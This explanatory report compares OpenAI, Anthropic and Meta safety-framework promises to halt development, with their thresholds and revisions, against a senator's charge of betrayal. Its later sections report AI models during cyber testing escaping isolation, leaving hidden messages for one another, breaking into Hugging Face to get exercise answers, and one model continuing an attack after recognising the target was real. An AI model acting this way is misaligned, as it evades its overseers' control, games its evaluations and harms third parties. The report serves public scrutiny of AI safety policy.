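OpenAI added a stricter requirement in the main text and repeated it in the chapter on judging safeguards. If a model under development reaches a Critical threshold, the company requires safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", whether or not it plans to release the model. A written standard alone would not satisfy this requirement, because a safeguard doesn't reduce any risk until it is implemented.

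Suppose OpenAI finds that a model has reached a Critical threshold, but it has no standard ready. It finishes writing the standard on day 10 and building the isolated computer systems the standard requires on day 60. The halt described in the table would end on day 10, but the main text would require development to wait until day 60. Sanders' paraphrase also implies day 60, so it accurately describes the framework as a whole, but not the sentence from which he quoted three words.

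The main text does not contain the word "halt", but its wording leaves OpenAI little room to argue that it may keep training while it adds the safeguards, because the period before the safeguards work is also part of development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the same reading as Sanders, that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place.

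The rule's history also supports Sanders. It dates back to a beta version published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). In that version, OpenAI allowed further development only of models whose risk after mitigation was "high" or below, and it promised to have mitigations ready by the time a model reached the critical level. It also counted a model as critical if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, which is closer to Sanders' worry about escaping models than any of the 2025 thresholds.

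Sanders' word "strong" is harder to match to OpenAI's wording. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it gave no figure for what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review posted online, argues that this phrase could serve as the test for any dangerous capability and so tells readers very little about how good the safeguards must be.

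In September, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders paraphrased the promise more loosely, as a commitment to halt development once the technology goes beyond the company's ability to operate it safely. That version leaves out the Critical threshold, which triggers the promise.

### What counts as Critical

Under the framework, a model is "Critical" only if it meets a written definition. The CIA director's comparison of AI models to nuclear weapons, which Sanders cited, is therefore not evidence that any model has reached that threshold.

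The definitions cover capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". OpenAI then defined both levels for each of the three categories it tracks.

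| Category | High | Critical (either test is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent; **or**, when connected to equipment, can take a regulated or novel biological threat through the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved |
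| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, with no human involved; **or**, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against well-protected targets from start to finish |
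| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Can fully automate AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent; **or** by a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

CDC Class A is a US government category of biological agents that spread easily and kill a large share of the people they infect.

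The main difference between the two biological thresholds is the novelty of the threat. A model that taught many novices to make a known weapon would be rated High, however many people it endangered, unless it also met one of the Critical tests. A model that helped scientists create a new virus, as in the news Sanders mentioned, would be rated Critical only if the virus were comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if the model did all of the work on a regulated or novel threat by itself.

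The cybersecurity tests are similarly demanding. The first requires success across many critical systems, so a model that finds serious flaws in one browser does not meet it. Breaking into one company's computers might meet the second, but only if the target was well protected and the model devised a new strategy when given a general goal.

For self-improvement, OpenAI called the superhuman research agent a leading indicator and faster progress, such as a new generation of models every four weeks, a lagging one. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three generations before the lagging indicator confirmed that the threshold had been reached. The blogger thezvi made this calculation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and concluded that the lagging indicator would come far too late, while accepting that OpenAI meant it as a backstop. Timely detection therefore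 depends mostly on the leading indicator, and OpenAI did not say how it would recognize a superhuman research scientist.

Escaping from a developer's control is not on the list. OpenAI classed self-replication and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which it promised to study but gave no High or Critical thresholds. An escape could still be evidence of Critical hacking ability if the method of escape met one of the cybersecurity tests.

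OpenAI may continue training a model rated High as long as its security meets the High standard, and it needs protections against misuse only before releasing a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity. The words Sanders quotes, "halt further development", therefore apply only to Critical models.

### How OpenAI would find a Critical model

OpenAI planned to start with automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that a model may have reached a threshold. If the results were unclear, it could order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts on the model's safeguards. When testing for the dangerous capabilities, it would use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI would base its decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on the test scores alone.

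The weakness of this procedure is that tests might come too late to halt development. OpenAI promised to test every covered model before deployment, but it committed to testing during development only if its forecasts suggested that a model might pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI did not set a testing schedule like Anthropic's from 2023.

OpenAI also acknowledged that any one round of tests shows only the minimum a model can do, since better techniques may bring out more. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the lack of a safety buffer. Without one, a model could pass the Critical threshold while its scores still placed it in High.

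For this reason, thezvi argued that pauses have to come before a model reaches Critical. In section 4.4 of the framework, OpenAI also requires additional safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability, but the halt in the table applies only once a model has that capability.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the test results, decides whether to treat a threshold as crossed, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI asked the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, which favors restricting one activity over stopping a whole program.

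The recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation and makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". It also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can decide without consulting the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

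*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by how strongly they push each decision-maker to act. It concludes that OpenAI requested some safety measures but demanded none, and that the chief executive could bypass the tests and override every safety recommendation. The paper's point that the framework is materially only a PDF file is weak because the same is true of any company's policy. Its point about the chief executive is stronger because it follows from the decision-making rules in Appendix B.

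The power to make the final decision does not let Altman, as chief executive, change what OpenAI promised. If he ordered work on a Critical model to continue without a written Critical standard, he would follow the decision procedure but break the promise in the table. A breach would be much harder to show if a standard existed and he judged modest safeguards sufficient, because the framework gives that judgment to him.

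Only the board could overrule Altman. thezvi doubted that it would, alluding to its failed attempt to remove him in 2023, and wrote, "It's Sam Altman's call." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* contains the same prediction. Both predictions are about how people would act, not what the text says, but they bear on how much outsiders could rely on the promise.

### If a rival releases a dangerous system

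Under Meta's framework, a rival's release could move a Meta model into a lower tier. OpenAI avoided this by using fixed baselines for its thresholds. It measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and its effect on research against the pace of research in 2024, so a competitor's release does not move an OpenAI model below the High or Critical threshold.

What a competitor can change is the safeguards. In section 4.3, OpenAI considered the possibility that another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

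- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to support this.

OpenAI did not say whether this allowance covers the Critical halt. The section mentions Critical systems, but it only allows the company to lower its safeguards, not to drop them or skip writing a standard. On the most plausible reading, OpenAI would still have to stop until it had a Critical standard, but a rival's conduct could shorten the halt by allowing a lower standard that is easier to meet.

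The first condition limits even that. If a rival had already released a tool that could break into most critical systems, another such model in OpenAI's laboratory might add little danger. If the rival had only trained the model and kept it secure, OpenAI's version would raise the overall risk because it would be another model someone could steal.

The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' deployed models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a deployment. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgment, so it could give weight to a competitor's release without announcing that it had lowered its requirements. The provision concerns deployment and does not cover how to judge safeguards during development.

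The allowance drew more attention in 2025 than the halt did. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. They left out the three conditions. They also treated Critical as a measure of the risk that remains after safeguards, but the 2025 framework uses the term for what a model can do before OpenAI adds them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

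OpenAI included the third condition expressly to avoid such a race. The condition may not be enough, since a company can be more protective than a reckless competitor and still be reckless. Stelling and colleagues objected that such provisions tie a company's standards to industry practice rather than to the absolute level of risk. thezvi worried that two companies would each accuse the other of recklessness, and wanted a trusted third party to compare their safeguards. He still welcomed the duty to announce any change, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes it too. If a company has to disclose that it has lowered its safeguards, critics can at least respond.

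### What "further development" covers

The table does not specify what OpenAI would stop developing, and the framework does not define "development". The promise could cover the model that reached the threshold, that model and its successors, or all of the company's training.

The surrounding text best supports the narrowest of these readings. OpenAI defined each threshold by what "the model" can do, and required safeguards during the development of "the covered system". The framework does not require OpenAI to stop training a weaker model, or one for a different purpose, because another model has become Critical.

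It is less clear whether the halt would cover successor models. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model under a new name, the result would almost certainly be Critical too, so renaming it would not avoid the halt. A larger model trained from scratch would not be covered at first, because it could do almost nothing. But OpenAI would almost certainly forecast that the new model would reach the Critical threshold, as its predecessor had. Section 4.4 would then require OpenAI to add safeguards during training, but not to cancel the project.

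Stopping work on one model might not be enough to prevent the danger of self-improvement, which is that AI speeds up research until people can no longer oversee it. If OpenAI stopped training its superhuman research agent but let the agent design the next model, the danger would remain. The words "halt further development" do not clearly forbid this. The main text comes closer to forbidding it, because safeguards that left the agent free to accelerate research would not sufficiently minimize the risk.

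The framework also leaves open whether OpenAI could continue work that makes a Critical model safer. The 2023 version allowed "safety-enhancing development", but the 2025 table has no such exception. As with Meta's promise, the sensible reading is that the halt applies only to work that makes the model more capable.

When OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, it did not treat the promise as covering all AI development, which is what Sanders asked it to pause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) refers to safeguards for "further development of this model" and announces a pause only in those Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company had also held back some larger training runs for future versions.

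### The missing Critical standard

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, no standard yet existed for Critical capabilities, so nobody outside the company could say what would end a halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the response to Critical capabilities as something OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out". thezvi wrote that he knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at that level. If he was right, OpenAI could not meet an honest standard, and a halt could last for years.

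Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 50 percent for its commitment to halt, the same as Meta. They gave OpenAI only 10 percent for stating how secure a dangerous model has to be, and noted that it described security measures and outside audits for High models but not for Critical ones. They also criticized the halting policy for not covering how to withdraw models already in use.

OpenAI stated in the framework that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before it had one. It had found in its evaluations that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It expected that to change soon, and focused the 2025 revision on the safeguards it would need next. It set the High thresholds partly to give itself time to prepare for Critical models. By the time a model reached High in self-improvement,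 for example, OpenAI expected to have made significant progress on the research and security that Critical models would require.

OpenAI also had a reason to rely on safeguards rather than limit what its models can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that some of AI's greatest benefits will come from the capabilities that the company tracks as dangerous. On this view, a halt gives the company time to build protections, after which development should continue.

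The reasoning is sound up to a point, since a detailed standard for models that nobody has built might well turn out to be wrong. Anthropic had made a similar choice in 2023 when it left ASL-4 undefined. But if OpenAI waited, it would have to write the standard when it already had a Critical model and a commercial reason to resume work on it. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its safeguards for training on September 28, 2026.

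## Whether the promises were still in force in August 2026

Sanders' charge of betrayal depends on the unstated premise that the promises he quoted still applied when he wrote. OpenAI's promise did. Anthropic had replaced its promises in February 2026 with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. By April, Meta had deleted the words "stop development" but kept most of what they required.

| Company | Words Sanders quoted | Corresponding words on August 10, 2026 |
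|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" if it cannot comply with its safety procedures | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| Meta | "we will stop development" if a model is critical and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "we will implement the measures outlined in Table 1", which allow development only if the risk is acceptable |
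| OpenAI | "halt further development" if a model is Critical | Unchanged |

### Anthropic's promise up to February 2026

Anthropic kept the substance of its 2023 promise for more than two years. Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, was a broad revision, but the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes it as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both open by describing the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 2.2 was still in force in January 2026, seven months before Sanders' letter.

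Within that commitment, Anthropic loosened several of the rules that could have led to a pause. In 2023, early signs that a model could replicate itself put it in ASL-3. From version 2.0 on, those signs led only to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer believed that such abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 protections. It also dropped its fixed tests and instead had to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the company but removes the definite cutoff that would have triggered a pause.

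With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a review of its first year under the policy. It admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. It judged the risk minimal in both cases and relaxed both rules, extending the maximum interval between tests from three months to six and replacing the buffer with informal estimates.

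Anthropic changed its policy twice in 2025 shortly before it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that May. On March 31, in version 2.1, it dropped the promise to define the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On May 14, in version 2.2, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the biological threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft.

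### Anthropic's promises after the rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026 and was a complete rewrite. Four smaller revisions followed, and the last, version 3.4 on July 8, was in force when Sanders wrote. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists recent changes to the policy, all of which match versions 3.2 to 3.4.

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are and publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The 2023 promise would belong with the industry recommendations, which include that the developer of a dangerous model make a strong argument that the model will not lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of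 these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, which it sets out in an appendix on competitors. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation once Anthropic has a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
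| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay development and deployment as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, and cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other two. If even one competitor is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, and Sanders was complaining about a race among careless companies. In 2023, Anthropic had rejected the idea that a rival's dangerous release could make its own acceptable.

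The evidence requirements narrow the promises further. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgment. For example, if a competitor keeps its safeguards secret, Anthropic may lack strong evidence that they are adequate, in which case the second promise would not apply.

The promises also cover fewer dangers. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could have to pause training if a model made biological weapons much easier to build. Since February 2026, the duty to delay has depended on whether a model can automate AI research. If a model helps with weapons but cannot automate AI research, Anthropic must keep up its protections but does not have to delay.

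Readers told Anthropic that some of the language in version 3.0 was unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too. Anthropic called this a clarification because it had always been free to pause, as every company is. The addition obliges Anthropic only to consider pausing.

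The new policy is stricter in one respect. Anthropic may want to go ahead with a dangerous model because competitors' models are already dangerous and its own would add little risk. The policy doesn't require a delay in that situation, but if this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report that contains it. In 2023, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about changes to the policy. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

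### The July change to the threshold

A month before the letter, Anthropic made the remaining promises harder to trigger. A model is highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Version 3.1 defined a dramatic speed-up as double the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much.

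Suppose AI used to advance by one unit a year and still does, but would now advance by only half a unit without help from AI. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without that help, so it passes the comparison in version 3.1, but it fails the one in version 3.4 because it is no faster than it used to be.

Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace may well stay steady. This is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose. The timing looks less suspicious because Anthropic later said it had met the higher threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors this on November 10, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold.

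### Anthropic's reasons and the objections to them

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company cannot control the risk from a whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

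In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic added three practical difficulties:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
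- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models crossed its thresholds, but American policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Feasibility.** Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. As an example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

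Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It instead restructured the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

Ambiguous test results are a weak reason for giving up the promise. They make it hard to convince other companies and governments that a danger is real, which was one of Anthropic's aims, but they do not stop Anthropic from taking precautions itself. Anthropic says it took precautions whenever it was unsure.

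Anthropic anticipated the feasibility problem in 2023, when it wrote that higher levels might require research breakthroughs and promised to pause in the meantime. If the safeguards for ASL-4 are out of reach, the original policy calls for a long pause, and the rewrite removes that promise in the case where it would have been hardest to keep.

The argument from competition is better. A pause by one company could do harm if the others raced ahead. But Anthropic knew about competitors in 2023 and still chose a much narrower exception than the one METR had suggested. By 2026, Anthropic had changed its estimate of how others would behave, and that estimate is open to question. In the same announcement, Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. If competitors copy Anthropic when it raises its standards, they may also copy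 it when it lowers them, and a calculation that treats their behavior as fixed ignores that possibility.

Greenblatt had warned that Anthropic could end a pause by weakening the policy. The company instead changed the policy before a pause had begun. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, credited the company with bold stands, some of them to its own disadvantage, but thought that a company could be the best available and still not be good enough.

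### Meta's new framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* keeps the sentence that Sanders quoted, but without the words "stop development". Meta now promises only to implement the measures in the framework's table, where the response to a critical model has changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta had made these changes by April 2026, and it gives no specific reason for them in the new framework's introduction.

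Meta would still have to stop work on a critical model, at least until the safeguards were ready, though those two passages alone suggest that it had abandoned the promise. Under the new heading, Meta says it will proceed with developing such a model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". Below the table, it says it will continue only when it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to the moderate tier. It also argues that the security such a model needs, including strict limits on who can reach its weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

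Meta's rule for resuming work is now stricter. In 2025, the company could resume once it had identified adequate mitigations, but now it must first put them in place and confirm that they work.

Meta also widened the Critical tier. Previously, a model was critical only if releasing it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta kept a slightly looser version of that test for deployment and added a second test, under which a model is also critical if continuing to develop it "could substantially contribute" to one of the threat scenarios. The second test applies even if there are other ways to carry out the attack, and regardless of how Meta plans to release the model.

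A competitor's release is also less likely to make a Meta model look harmless. Meta used to list an outcome only if nobody could bring it about with existing tools, which might include a rival's AI model. Now it asks whether anyone could bring the outcome about without general-purpose AI. In its cybersecurity scenarios, Meta compares the cost or speed of an attack with what would be possible without the most advanced AI.

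Meta's third extension, loss of control, is the most relevant to Sanders' letter. Meta defines it as a situation where people cannot direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. The two outcomes it lists are losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. In one scenario for the first outcome, new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. This is close to the condition in Anthropic's 2023 promise, which Anthropic no longer uses.

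Suppose a Meta model learns during training to disable the programs that monitor it. This would not have matched any threat scenario in the 2025 framework, and Meta could have kept training the model as long as it posed no risk of misuse. Under version 2, if Meta concluded that further training could substantially contribute to a loss of monitoring, the model would be critical, and Meta would have to stop training it until it had validated safeguards.

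So the promise now covers more, but its wording is weaker. The wording matters because "acceptable levels" in the table is vaguer than "stop", and Meta could rely on the table if the fuller explanation proved inconvenient. The tier also depends on the judgment of two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, whereas in 2025 Meta was to pause development as soon as a model "appears to" uniquely enable an attack. But Meta now promises to publish a report with each release that states and justifies the model's tier, which gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute.

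Sanders quoted the version with the more striking words, but he could have made a better case against Meta with the current text, because it covers loss of control.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI had invoked its promise three days before Sanders quoted it. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which obliged it to slow the model's development.

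When OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it was applying version 2, or at least a text with the same threshold and the same requirement. It described the level in nearly the same terms as the first of the two cybersecurity tests in version 2. It also said that a model at this level "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release", which is the rule in version 2's main text. The 2023 beta version instead judged a model by the risk that remained after mitigation.

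OpenAI also announced further measures after the letter, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. It said it was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards at every stage of training because of the evidence about Astra and because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. These measures add to the framework's requirements for development and do not replace them.

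On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to the public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability and says OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections. The release does not show that OpenAI had withdrawn the promise, because the framework always allowed work on a Critical model to continue once the safeguards were sufficient. Whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient bears on the separate question of whether OpenAI kept the promise.

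### Breach or retreat

Sanders' word "betrayal" could mean that a company broke a promise while it was in force, or that it withdrew or weakened the promise first. To show that Anthropic broke its promise, he would have to find a time when the old promise still applied and the company lacked the safeguards it required. To show that Anthropic withdrew or weakened the promise, he needs only the two versions of the policy.

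In the companies' defense, they never hid that the promises could change. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a procedure for amending it, and the company says it always planned the policy as a living document. Meta says it will review its framework at least once a year. Anyone who read Anthropic's whole policy would have known that the company was promising to follow its current policy and announce any changes, rather than to keep one sentence forever. On this view, Anthropic kept its promise when it published the new version, with its reasons, in February 2026.

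This defense covers only what a company does after the change. If Anthropic had been required to pause before February 24, 2026, the rewrite could not have removed that obligation. The only lapses it admitted from the early period were procedural, such as the late tests. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

The argument against revisable promises is that a promise to stop doesn't constrain a company until the condition for stopping is close, so a company that can drop the promise at that point has given up very little. Anthropic's record gives this argument some support. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds for AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced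 the policy. Anthropic said openly in the announcement that it was acting before it reached the levels whose requirements it might not be able to meet.

The promise may still have been useful. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and it had ASL-3 safeguards running in 2025. A promise to stop can change what a company does for years before it would have to stop. But the critics are right about what happens when that point arrives. The old promise was most valuable as an assurance that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its most dangerous models safe, and the company withdrew that assurance as those models became a nearer prospect.

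The reason for a revision also matters. When Anthropic decided in 2024 that a modest ability to replicate did not call for ASL-3 protections, it was correcting a guess about danger, which any sensible policy has to allow. In 2026, it still held that the most dangerous models need extraordinary safeguards, and recommended them to the whole industry, but stopped promising to have them itself. Anthropic seems to accept that such changes are suspect, since it says it will try not to lower the safety goals it now publishes "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The 2026 rewrite does not look good by that standard, because one of the three difficulties Anthropic stated was that the requirements were too hard to meet alone.

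Sanders could also cite the Seoul commitments, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their limits. A company cannot cancel an agreement with governments by rewriting its own policy. But each company sets its own limits, so a company that changes its limits also changes what the agreement requires of it.

As of August 2026, Anthropic could be accused of retreating from the quoted promise, but not of breaking it. Meta had retreated from the word "stop", but it could still be accused of breaking its new rules if it kept developing a critical model without validated safeguards. OpenAI could be accused only of breaking its promise, because the promise was still in force.

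A company that drops a promise can still voluntarily do what it had promised. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. This resembles the condition of the 2023 promise, in which Anthropic required itself to hold models back, although the pause covers release and not training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has a section on what he calls Anthropic's "voluntary actions", and writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

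## Whether the thresholds had been reached

When Sanders wrote that AI capabilities had reached a critical threshold, one model, OpenAI's Astra, probably had. But he did not mention Astra, and relied instead on break-ins by AI models during testing, a study in which scientists used AI to design viruses, and a remark by the CIA director. None of these shows that a model had crossed a threshold in the three frameworks, though the break-in at Hugging Face comes close.

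### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sanders wrote that OpenAI had "lost control of an AI model", which then hacked into another company's computers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21. The company had been using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the protections that normally block such work so that it could see the most the models could do, and it ran the models in an environment without direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the exercises.

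OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), came out after the letter. It attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Many copies of the model, working on separate exercises, found a way to leave each other messages and shared what they learned. They also took over part of OpenAI's own research network. The hardest exercises prompted much of this activity. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises the copies discussed.

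OpenAI's barriers failed, and so did its oversight. One of its teams had noticed messages and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of these findings. OpenAI restarted the tests, and within days the models had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI discovered the activity through an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

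"Lost control" is therefore a fair description. It is harder to say whether the research model was also Critical. One of OpenAI's two cybersecurity tests is whether a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new strategy against well-protected targets. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but they worked out that it might hold the answers and got to those answers through previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems. OpenAI concluded that advanced models can exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems".

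There are two reasons for doubt. The models got some of their access from login details left exposed on the internet, so the targets may not have been well protected at every point. Many copies also worked together for days with a great deal of computing power, so it is hard to tell what one copy could do alone. The second reason is weaker, because an attacker with enough money could also run many copies.

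OpenAI did not rate the research model Critical. On August 7, it said it had assessed its previous models at the High threshold, and it later called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical. In July, OpenAI had promised to review the incident under the Preparedness Framework after its investigation. Asking for that review and for the reasons behind the research model's rating would have been a stronger challenge from Sanders than treating the break-in as proof.

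### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Sanders wrote that Anthropic's and Meta's models had "similarly escaped their control". Their models did break into real organizations, but without having to escape, because someone had left the internet connection open.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models treated real computers as part of the exercise and got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords.

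Three different models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but continued the attack. It obtained login details and a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. It then published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
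- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' aims. That description fits the research model well and Mythos 5 partly. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because correcting its false belief did not change its behavior.

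Meta's case became public on August 5. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Irregular had again left a connection open by mistake, and a Meta model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular called it the same problem Anthropic had reported and denied that it involved a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the other company's internal systems. Meta declined to give further details, according to a radio interview published by WUWM (2026).

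On August 7, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg about the same incident. Like Sanders, she did not clearly distinguish between the cases. She wrote of "successful efforts by these models" to reach the internet, although models from two of the three companies had found the connection already open. But she did not claim that Meta had crossed a threshold. She asked how the test environment was meant to isolate the model, who could approve tests with weaker safeguards, and whether anyone was monitoring the tests as they ran. Those questions fit the evidence better, because a company can contain its models badly regardless of how capable they are.

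### Whether such incidents trigger the promises

An escape alone does not trigger any of the three promises, so the incidents mattered only if they showed that a model had a dangerous ability or that a company lacked a required safeguard.

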